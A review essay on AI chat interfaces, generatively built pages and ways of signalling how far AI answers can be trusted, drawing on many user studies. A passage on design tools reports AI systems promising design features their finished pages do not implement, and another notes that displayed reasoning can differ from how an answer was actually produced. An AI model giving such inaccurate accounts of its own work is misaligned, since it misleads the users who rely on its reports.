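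Chat is easy to learn. Some of Ueno and colleagues' students preferred it even for open-ended exploration because it was familiar and simple, and Amin and colleagues' participants still wanted an ordinary chat for quick questions. In the factory experiment, managers who rated their own data skills lowest were 12 points more accurate with chat than with the dashboard. That result is only suggestive, because the planned comparison between managers with high and low skills was not significant.

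For some people, chat may be the only usable option. Someone who cannot control a pointer precisely may be able to speak or type, and someone who finds a crowded screen hard to follow may manage one message at a time. Screen readers, which read the screen aloud for blind people, can go through a list of messages in order, but a canvas of scattered boxes has no obvious order. These points are inferred from how the software works, since none of these experiments compared the interfaces for such users. Developers can make selection work from the keyboard, so direct manipulation need not exclude people who can't use a mouse.

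### Which tasks suit which form

| Feature of the task | Form that suits it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| One part must change and the rest must stay the same | Selecting the part | Small experiment with an old model |
| The part has a clear name, as in code | Either | Same experiment |
| A change applies throughout, or to a whole class of objects | Words | Observation and argument |
| The same few operations come up again and again | Buttons | Ratings by 20 educators |
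| Nobody foresaw the request | Words | Argument |
| The user needs one fact from a large set of data | Chat | Experiment with 134 managers |
| The user must compare many figures | A persistent display, possibly with chat | Theory, with weak support from the same experiment |
| Several alternatives are open at once | A canvas | Preferences and behaviour of 20 students |
| The user cannot use a pointer or a complex screen | Speech or typing | Argument |

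Many jobs have more than one of these features. The tenant may want to describe her first draft in words and then select the paragraph that sounds angry. Masson and colleagues suggest that users could also select objects by typing. Typing "all red circles" would highlight them, and the user could click to remove one before changing the rest. For factory data, Figliè and colleagues propose a chatbot that answers the first question and then opens the relevant chart, where the manager can check the answer and compare it with other figures.

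## Answers that arrive as interactive tools

Language models can write code, so a chatbot can build a chart when a factory manager asks for one, rather than only open a chart that someone has already built. Researchers use the term generative UI for an interface, such as a calculator or an interactive chart, that a model builds for a single request.

Suppose the tenant moved out on the 10th of a 30-day month and wants to split a £240 electricity bill with her two former flatmates. A text answer would give her an amount to pay. A generated bill splitter would also have fields for the total and the moving date, so she could correct the date without writing another message. But she might not be able to see how it calculated her share.

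### Text, ready-made parts and generated pages

| Form of the answer | What the model writes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Formatted text | Words, headings, lists and tables | The user can't operate anything in it |
| Parts from a library | A choice of parts, and the values to put in them | It can do only what the library's designers foresaw |
| Fully generated page | All the code for the page | It is slow to produce and may contain bugs |

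Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026), in *Generative UI*, call the middle option "Templated UI". One version is Google's A2UI format, which Xie and Xie (2026) describe in *Software as Content*. The model sends a list of parts, such as a date field and a button, and the app draws them in its own style, so the user's device doesn't have to run unreviewed code that a model has just written. A fully generated page lacks that protection, but it can be a physics simulation or a game that no library contains.

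In October 2026, ChatGPT gained Intelligent UI, which can answer with diagrams, side-by-side comparisons, games, calculators and bill splitters, according to OpenAI's release notes. ChatGPT chooses the format automatically and can still reply in plain text. GPT-6 can also begin its answer while it is still reasoning or using tools, then add more findings without another prompt. Paying users got Intelligent UI first, and OpenAI began extending it to free users the next day. It doesn't work with the Pro reasoning option, which uses the GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI doesn't specify in the release notes whether ChatGPT assembles its tools from ready-made parts or writes all their code.

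### From a request to a working page

*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can create a full page in response to a request such as "I want to understand quantum physics principles".

A language model first turns the request into a specification, which lists the main goal, the features and the kinds of control the page needs. It then plans the screens as a directed graph G = (V, T), where V is the set of screens and T is the set of possible moves between them, each triggered by an action such as a click. For the quantum physics request, the path leads from a home screen to tutorials, a simulation and a glossary.

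The plan also describes how each component behaves, using a finite state machine, M = (S, E, δ, s₀). S is the set of states the component can be in, E is the set of events that can affect it, δ is the rule that gives the next state, and s₀ is the starting state. A pop-up window for glossary entries might work like this:

S = {closed, open}

E = {click a term, click the cross}

δ(closed, click a term) = open

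δ(open, click the cross) = closed

s₀ = closed

The model then writes the code for the page. Its input includes the request, the plan, material from a web search, and ready-made components from a library, such as a map or a calculator. The fully generated page can therefore still contain some of these components.

Finally, a model writes a marking scheme for this request. For quantum physics, the criteria included visual structure, clarity and how well the page explained the physics. The system produces several versions, scores each out of 100 and generates new ones from the best version and its evaluation. It stops when a page scores at least 90, or after five rounds.

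Chen and colleagues had people compare the full system with simpler versions. A version that wrote the page only once won 17% of comparisons and lost 78%. A version that revised the page repeatedly, but used the same marking scheme for all requests, won 31% and lost 54%. Replacing the formal plan with a description in ordinary language lowered the one-attempt version's wins only from 17% to 13%, so the formal plan seems to matter less. None of these steps guarantees that the physics is right. The score is a model's judgement against criteria that a model wrote, so a page with a factual error could still reach 90.

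Leviathan and colleagues, at Google, use a simpler process. They give the model one long set of instructions and access to web search and image generation, then use small programs to repair common faults in its code. This works much better with newer models. On one set of prompts, 60% of the pages from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had output errors, compared with none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3.

### Which answers people prefer

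Chen and colleagues tested their system on 100 requests that Claude 3.7 had written, spread evenly over ten fields. They recruited 428 people in the US, all graduates who regularly used chatbots, to compare pairs of answers. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Leviathan and colleagues used 92 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had two raters judge each pair.

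| Study | Alternative to the generated interface | Preferred the generated interface | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chat with Claude 3.7, artifacts removed | 84% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | Chat with GPT-4o | 69% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues | Chat, for people's own requests | 50.8% | 41.1% |
| Leviathan and colleagues | Formatted text | 82.8% | 13.9% |
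| Leviathan and colleagues | Website by a human expert | 35.3% | 50.0% |

The 84% comes from a comparison that favoured the generated pages. Claude had produced an artifact in the panel beside the chat in 26% of its replies. The researchers removed the artifacts to compare generated interfaces with text alone. But Claude's users would normally have seen them, and text written to accompany an artifact may make little sense without it. The smaller lead over GPT-4o is probably a better guide, although the two models also write differently.

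Preference for the generated interface ranged from 93.8% in data analysis to 50% in advanced AI and machine learning, but the exact percentages are not reliable because each field had only about ten requests. Chen and colleagues suggest that ordinary text still works well for mathematical explanations. Annotators' comments suggest that a generated interface can also be unnecessary for a simple how-to question.

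The results were much closer when 76 people each supplied five requests of the kind they normally gave a chatbot. Generated interfaces won on 193 requests and lost on 156, with 31 ties, which Chen and colleagues call a clear advantage. But if people had no preference, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in twenty, even treating all 380 judgements as independent. The requests included personal and emotional ones, which the original 100 had largely left out, so this result is better evidence about everyday use than the 84%.

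To compare its system with human experts, Google hired web developers to build sites for the prompts and encouraged them to use AI tools. Raters preferred the developers' sites in half the comparisons. The paper describes the system's pages as at least comparable in the other half, which includes the 14.7% of comparisons where raters had no preference. Raters saw pages generated in advance, so the wait, often a minute or two per page, couldn't affect their choice.

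### Whether people do better with them

Appearance explains some of this preference. The generated interface had its biggest lead over Claude's text on visual appeal, at 89% to 3%. Annotators also commented on appearance and engagement more than anything else. Of the comments about credibility, 86.5% favoured the generated interface. Some people called it more professional even though they thought both answers were reasonable. Chen and colleagues warn that a polished page may make users overconfident when its content is wrong.

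Like other preference ratings, these can't show whether people got better results. Researchers would have to test people's knowledge afterwards to find out whether the quantum physics page teaches more than text does, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Leviathan and colleagues did this.

*When Interfaces Speak* (October 2026) comes closer to measuring results. Six reviewers worked on 100 tasks, such as making or changing a booking, with an agent that could update a database. For each task, three reviewers used a generated form and the other three used text. A model had converted the form into text, so both versions contained the same options and details. Reviewers needed an average of 1.2 rounds with the form and 3.4 with text.

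A round was one message or submitted form, plus the agent's response. A form with five fields therefore counted as one round, however long it took to fill in. The result shows that forms can replace several exchanges, but not that they save time or effort. It also doesn't show whether people were more accurate, because every interaction continued until the agent had made the correct change.

The reviewers also saw only tasks for which four different models had produced usable forms in every trial, but many generated forms fail. The researchers separately examined 1,200 sessions with a simulated user, and 800 of them failed. In 52% of the failures, the simulated user never completed a valid interaction with the form, though the simulated user itself may have been at fault in some of these. One form allowed only one hotel when the task required two, and another fixed the cabin class at Economy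 for someone who wanted Premium Economy. In a chat, the user could have typed the right answer.

The same paper does report one accuracy result. Averaged over nine models, the system with generated forms completed 4.5 percentage points more of the tasks than smolagents, a text-based system (95% interval 2.4 to 6.6). A task counted as complete if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The users were again simulated. The two systems also differed in how they searched for information and carried out actions, so the forms may not have caused the whole improvement.

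There is some evidence that generated interfaces benefit real people. Xie and Xie cite an experiment with GenerativeGUI, which adds small generated forms to a chat to ask clarifying questions. People finished sooner and reported less mental demand than with text alone, but the forms could make the exchange less effective when they offered too few options.

### Charts that look right

A chart can be easy to read and still mislead. Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Visualizing*, observed 20 people with no training or professional experience in data analysis or design as they used ChatGPT to explore data about films or cars. Their 60 sessions produced 178 charts, of which the researchers judged 22 unusable and another 20 of little use. The charts averaged nearly two design flaws each, most often missing units, unsuitable labels or a cut-off axis.

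Participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 3.9. Several said they trusted ChatGPT because the charts looked clear, and the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data. Verification is awkward here because users would normally check ChatGPT's conclusions against the chart, which ChatGPT also produced.

Some of the most serious problems were invisible on the screen. Two participants got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings over the years, but with opposite trends, because one chart showed the average per film and the other the total for all films. Both can be correct. If a studio makes 100 films at $10 million each one year and 50 at $15 million each a few years later, its average budget rises by half while its total spending falls by a quarter. The participants hadn't specified which they wanted, and ChatGPT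 often didn't disclose such choices.

The tenant's bill splitter could contain the same kind of hidden choice. If it divides each day's cost among the people living there that day, she owes £26.67. If it charges everyone the same daily rate for the days they lived there, she owes £34.29. Either rule is defensible, but a page that shows only one result gives her no reason to think of the other. Stating the rule on the page would let her discuss it with her flatmates.

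It is less clear how much harm the flawed charts did. Participants wrote down three to five findings per session, or 180 to 300 in total. Only 11 were factually wrong, and 10 of those came from charts with design problems. The study had no group working without AI, and people with so little experience might have made worse charts on their own, or none. Participants who noticed a fault couldn't always fix it, and 11 of 16 attempts to reduce clutter failed. ChatGPT never clearly identified any of the 42 poor charts as a problem, and at best it suggested an optional improvement.

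Five participants said that they would trust ChatGPT more if it explained its choices. Such explanations help only if they match what the model has built. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, checked this for 120 interfaces from five tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt. While producing an interface, these tools also describe its design, for example by promising tabs that work from the keyboard. Two evaluators compared every specific promise with the finished page and calculated:

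fidelity = (promises fully kept + 0.5 × promises partly kept) ÷ all promises

The average score was 0.75, ranging from 0.53 for Firebase Studio to 0.87 for Claude. For tasks that depended mainly on how the page behaved, such as making a reservation, the average was only 0.66. The paper summarises the overall result as a failure to implement about a quarter of the design reasons. This is a little too simple, because a tool that fully implemented half of its design reasons and partly implemented the rest would also score 0.75.

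The researchers also tested whether the tools met two established design principles that each request implied but didn't state, such as showing users what the system is doing or helping them recover from an error. On the tasks about behaviour, four of the five tools each met at most one of 16 principles, while ChatGPT met six. People are likely to miss these faults when they first look at a page. They won't discover that the promised keyboard controls don't work if they are using a mouse, or that they can't undo a mistake until they make one.

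Imteyaz and colleagues examined the pages without testing users, so they didn't measure how many people believe the explanations. They studied tools for designing whole websites and apps, so the figures may differ for a small calculator in a chat. Still, a written claim that a page is accessible or handles errors is weak evidence that the claim is true.

### Waiting for a page and finding the controls again

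A wait of a minute or two may be acceptable to someone studying quantum physics for an evening, but not to someone who wants to split a bill. The repeated revisions in Chen and colleagues' method can take several minutes. Leviathan and colleagues could roughly halve the wait by displaying parts of the page as the model wrote them. In *When Interfaces Speak*, at least two reviewers found the wait acceptable for 85 of the 100 tasks, but only three people judged each task.

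Building a page only when it is useful would avoid many of these delays. Chen and colleagues' system builds one for every request, but they suggest adding a step that decides whether the user needs to interact with anything. ChatGPT makes this decision when it automatically chooses a format, and showing text early gives people something to read while the page is built. The choice can still be wrong, so the tenant may get a bill splitter when she wanted only the amount, or a paragraph when she wanted to try several dates.

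A generated interface can also change from one request to the next. An ordinary calculator's buttons stay in the same place, so people stop having to look for them. If the tenant asks for another bill splitter next month, the date field may have moved or become a slider. Chen and colleagues note that earlier interfaces that adapted to their users sometimes became less predictable and harder to control.

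Leviathan and colleagues found that more detailed instructions about colours and fonts gave their pages a consistent style. The controls can still end up in different places, though. Parts from a library are more predictable because a date field, for example, works the same way wherever it appears. If the product allows it, the tenant could also save a bill splitter she likes and reuse it.

Xie and Xie propose keeping one interface throughout a task and updating it as the user works. In an ordinary chat, a generated page belongs to one reply, and the user typically has to write another message to change it. In their design, clicking a control can also send an instruction to the agent. They represent the interface at step t as:

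sₜ = (Vₜ, Φₜ, Cₜ)

V is what the user sees and Φ is the set of available actions, including typing a message. C is the information the agent keeps, such as search results and the user's preferences. Each action leads to an update, Δ, which produces the next version:

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ ⊕ Δ

Suppose someone comparing hire cars filters for prices below £500. The software sends the agent an exact instruction with the field "price", the operator "less than" and the value 500. The agent searches again if necessary and updates the list. The filter stays on the screen, where the user can see and change it. This could help prevent models from losing requirements in long conversations, since the £500 limit is no longer in an old message.

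Xie and Xie still recommend text for simple facts and short clarifications, and they keep a text box for anything the controls don't cover. They built a working system and tried it on tasks that involved choosing, exploring and carrying out actions. This shows the design is feasible, but they didn't measure whether people worked faster or made fewer mistakes with it.

### Screen readers and missing sources

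Generated interfaces can make existing websites easier to use for some disabled people. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) reports an experiment with 15 screen reader users and a browser extension based on GPT-4o. The extension rebuilt cluttered shopping pages as plain text with headings in a sensible order. The typical task time fell from about 130 seconds on the original page to about 25, and participants' average rating rose from 3.1 to 5.0 out of 5.

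Those 25 seconds can't include rebuilding the page, which took one to five minutes. Someone who visits a page once would save about 105 seconds on the task but might wait longer than that for the new version. The extension would save time overall if people used a page repeatedly, or if the shop prepared the accessible version in advance.

A newly generated page can also be hard to use with a screen reader. Some forms in *When Interfaces Speak* failed because their controls lacked usable labels in the page's code. Both the simulated user and screen readers need those labels to find the controls. Fixed components from a library are safer in this respect because developers can test them with screen readers once and reuse them. A fully generated page may not be tested before it is shown, so a missing label may go unnoticed until a user needs it.

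Rebuilding a page can also remove information. By an automatic measure, the rebuilt shopping pages were on average 96% similar in meaning to the originals, yet one had lost its link to an extended warranty. A single missing link may barely change an overall similarity score, and a blind shopper who hears only the new version has no obvious way to notice the loss. Some participants asked how they could tell what had changed and how to return to the original. A list of changes and a button for the original page would let them do both.

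Source links in generated answers could also go missing, as the warranty link did. Text can have a link beside each claim, but a model that turns the same material into a chart or calculator has to find another place for the links, and may leave them out. If the tenant's bill splitter looked up the price of electricity, for example, it might display £240 without showing which supplier's price it had used or when that price applied. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

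## Showing how far an answer can be trusted

The tenant can't tell from her bill splitter where the £240 came from, and it can be similarly hard to tell how reliable a chatbot's written answer is. Suppose she asks what "joint tenancy" means, and then how long her landlord has to return the deposit. Many guides to renting explain the first, while the second depends on where she lives and may have changed since the model was trained. The second answer is more likely to be wrong, but she can't tell that from the way the two answers are written.

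Because a language model predicts likely words, a false statement can read as smoothly as a true one, and chat software displays both in the same layout. People often rely on visible flaws to notice errors. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds of those who used language models had come across a false answer, and 58% of this group said that poor content gave it away. A well-written false answer lacks that clue, and 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever received a false answer.

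### A notice under every answer

The major chat products display a standing notice that the model can make mistakes. This may make a new user more careful in general, but it can't help the tenant decide which of her two answers to look up, because it applies equally to both. The odds that an answer is right change only if a signal is more common with right answers than with wrong ones, or the reverse:

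odds after seeing the signal = odds before × (share of right answers with the signal ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If the same notice accompanies every answer, an answer with the notice still has an 80% chance of being right. If the model instead hedged on 10% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a hedged answer would have a 40% chance of being right and an unhedged one a 90% chance.

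Evidence on how these notices affect behaviour is mixed. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts that had a disclaimer in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top, or had no disclaimer. Placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.26 for the banner. Todkar also suggests that a disclaimer can increase trust by making the AI seem honest, but bases this on some participants' comments. By contrast, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, cite controlled research in which simple, persistent disclaimers were effective.

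Lowering trust in every answer would reduce over-reliance, but it would also make people reject more right answers. Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who already trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. A signal helps users tell right answers from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept each.

### Confidence as a number

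Software can estimate a model's confidence in three main ways. It can use the probability that the model calculates for each word before writing it. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the software can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. It can also ask the model how sure it is, or generate several answers and check whether they agree.

None of these signals directly measures whether an answer is true. A word can have a low probability just because "return", "repay" and "refund" would all fit the sentence. Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage tend to overstate it, and a model that has learned something false may repeat it every time it is asked the same question.

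Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how confident models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They couldn't see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its word probabilities. In an illustration from the paper, the model's confidence is 46% and the reader's is 95%.

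The researchers used two measures. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. They sorted answers into groups of similar confidence and averaged the mismatch, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − accuracy|)

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of people reading their explanations scored only 0.59 or 0.60. People were also worse calibrated, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence scores therefore contained useful information about reliability that their explanations did not convey.

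These models are old, and the researchers chose questions across the whole range of confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. The exact gap may not apply to everyday questions or to current models.

Displaying the model's confidence would help only if the confidence shown was accurate. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a user checks every answer the display marks as doubtful and corrects any mistakes. She would still miss any wrong answers that the display didn't mark.

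| Display | Answers she looks up | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks 20 answers, 12 of them wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Marks 20 answers at random | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Shows "80% sure" beside every answer | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The random marks take as much of her time as the good ones but are no better than picking 20 answers at random herself. They could even do harm if she would otherwise have looked up some of the unmarked answers. The last display is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 100 answers are right, but it doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers, so it is as uninformative as the standing notice.

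### Confidence in words

Most people would probably find "I'm not sure" easier to understand than a percentage, and the wording strongly affects whether they rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those beginning "I am certain it's" 96% of the time. The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although a writer might use the two interchangeably. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, and Steyvers and colleagues note that the answers didn't come from actual models.

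In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. People believed the answers more when the explanations sounded surer or were longer. But longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." A chatbot that writes longer explanations than necessary may therefore gain unwarranted trust.

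To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, the researchers then kept only the responses where the two happened to match. No participant used a system that always matched them. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

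People can do more to check an answer when they have other sources. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of which were wrong, and could follow its links or search the web. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

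| | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a significant difference. They improved people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong without reducing it on questions the AI got right. Kim and colleagues describe the hedges as poorly calibrated, so they probably helped more by prompting people to check answers than by indicating which answers were wrong. People who saw these hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones.

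The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which a company might not welcome. Participants who saw the hedges were still no more accurate than people who had no AI, though this was a severe test because the AI was wrong half the time.

### One score or many

An answer about a deposit may combine a well-known rule with a doubtful number of days, and a single score can't show the tenant which part to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. The answers were the same for everyone, but each group of 48 saw a different display:

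- The first group saw no uncertainty information.
- The second saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, which the model had estimated itself.
- The third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score based on the model's own estimate.
- The fourth saw individual words highlighted in darker red the less probable they were, and could adjust how many the software highlighted.

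Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

| | No display | One score | Scores for arguments | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Highlighting words significantly increased agreement with the AI, by about 6 points when the AI was right and by 6 to 11 points when it was wrong (the paper gives two sets of estimates). The highlights therefore seem to have raised trust whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because a few red words make the rest of the text look safe. Some participants used the highlights to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

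The diagram reduced checking but didn't affect agreement. Participants opened a link on 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a substitute for looking elsewhere. This is worrying because the diagram's scores came from the same model as the answer. Both the diagram and the single score made people less confident in their own answers, but no display significantly changed accuracy.

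The experiment can't establish that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in appearance and in how their confidence scores were calculated. A diagram, for example, might discourage people from opening links simply because it takes time to read. The researchers argue that each level of detail requires its own method in practice. The experiment is therefore a fair comparison of three possible products, but a weaker test of how finely to divide an answer. The researchers also didn't correct the scores for any overconfidence, so better scores might have led to better decisions.

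### Source links and explanations

A source link lets the tenant check the chatbot's claim against a page someone else wrote. Chatbots also tend to explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested links and explanations in an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI got half of them wrong, and its answers came with three links, an explanation, both or neither.

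| Added to the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People accepted wrong answers so often because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Links made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the links, as many chatbots do, removed most of the links' benefit when the AI was wrong.

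Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When there was no explanation, people opened links for 28% of the right answers and 28% of the wrong ones, so they evidently couldn't tell which answers needed checking. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link and 24% if they didn't, though people who open links may be more careful in other ways too. Even on these questions, links raised people's average confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7, although most of those answers were wrong.

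The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, so anyone who read them had a good chance of finding a mistake. Other links may be worse, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when the support behind them is weak. Ryser and colleagues cite research in which people trusted answers with invented or irrelevant references until they checked the references, so links are useful mainly to people who open them.

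In the first experiment of *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations made statements about data seem more accurate, but every statement was correct. That result alone doesn't show whether citations help people tell correct statements from incorrect ones or just make all statements more convincing.

Explanations can help people reject a wrong answer when they contradict it. In one case, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People could notice this without outside knowledge. They agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contained such a contradiction, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction,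 and those questions may have differed in other ways. A consistent explanation is also weak evidence that an answer is right, since the researchers obtained the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

A reader given a link to a 15-page paper still has to find the relevant sentence. PaperTrail, a prototype built by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, uses a language model to split both the answer and the source papers into separate claims, then matches them. The user can click a claim in the answer to see the corresponding claim and evidence from a paper. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out.

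In a test of PaperTrail, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two drafts that a language model had written about Mars missions, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. The simpler interface also had source links, which opened the exact passage behind a sentence, so the test compared two ways of showing evidence.

| | Simpler interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
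| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations (d = 0.44), but reliance did not measurably change. Here reliance means how much of the draft people left alone:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

The software ignored common words such as "the". The score differs from the over-reliance rates in earlier experiments because it doesn't count mistakes. Someone who found and corrected the only error in a 300-word draft, a single figure, would score about 0.99, almost the same as someone who hadn't read the draft. A person could also distrust the draft, check it carefully and conclude that it needed no changes.

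Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap between trust and behaviour, one of which is that learning the interface took effort away from editing. This is plausible because participants found PaperTrail less usable, replies took about 90 seconds, and the instructions suggested finishing each task in around 20 minutes. More than half of participants mentioned time pressure, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

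Another explanation is that people trusted the model less but trusted the system as a whole more, because it let them see the evidence. The experiment did not measure trust in the system separately. A third explanation is that PaperTrail made some people more cautious and others less cautious, and the two effects cancelled out. Reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail, with a standard deviation of 0.29 instead of 0.21, but this is only weak evidence because there were so few participants.

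The small sample also means that the study could have missed a real change in reliance. Another 12 people finished the study, but the researchers excluded them for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or being unable to engage because the system was too slow. Average reliance rose slightly, so the data give no sign that PaperTrail made people edit more, but they can't rule out a modest effect. They also don't show whether the drop in trust was an improvement, because that would require counting the errors in each draft and how many of those errors people found.

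### Displayed reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers have found that this reasoning can differ from the calculation that produced the answer, though it may look like a record of how the model reached its conclusion. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026).

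Palod and colleagues gave high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different beside the answer. The acceptance rates in this table were calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy and for how often participants recognised right answers.

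| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only about 2. It also led to as many correct judgements as showing arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that displayed reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against really help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but these results don't support so sharp a contrast.

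Palod and colleagues also state that reasoning increased "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their table, the rate was 41.9% with full reasoning and 47.3% with no explanation, the highest of any group. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects.

Arguments for and against were the only addition that noticeably reduced how often people accepted wrong answers, from 53% to 47%. That is the more important improvement if acting on a mistake could do serious harm. But each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so a difference of 6 points could easily be chance. The summary, which most resembles what the large companies display, made little difference. Even in the two best groups, people misjudged about four answers in ten, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

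## Making users think before they accept an answer

Source links help only people who open them, and many people don't. Friction adds a step that delays the answer or requires the user to do something before she can use it. It is meant to make people weigh the evidence themselves, whereas confidence displays and explanations inform them about the AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also draws this distinction. Unlike a break reminder, friction isn't primarily meant to reduce chatbot use.

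Take the tenant's question about how long her landlord has to return the deposit.

| Form of friction | What it would mean for her |
|---|---|
| Answering first | She types her own guess before the reply appears |
| Delayed output | The reply appears after 30 seconds |
| Partial output | She gets the name of the relevant law and has to look up the deadline |
| Required edit or justification | She has to write why she accepts the answer before she can copy it |
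| Checkpoint | The software finishes her letter only after she confirms the deadline |

Any of these might make her realise that the deadline depends on where she lives. But only the partial answer helps her find the right number, because it points her to the law.

### Cognitive forcing

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a deliberate pause to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to decisions made with AI. They argued that people usually decide whether to follow an AI based on a general impression of it, rather than thinking through each recommendation.

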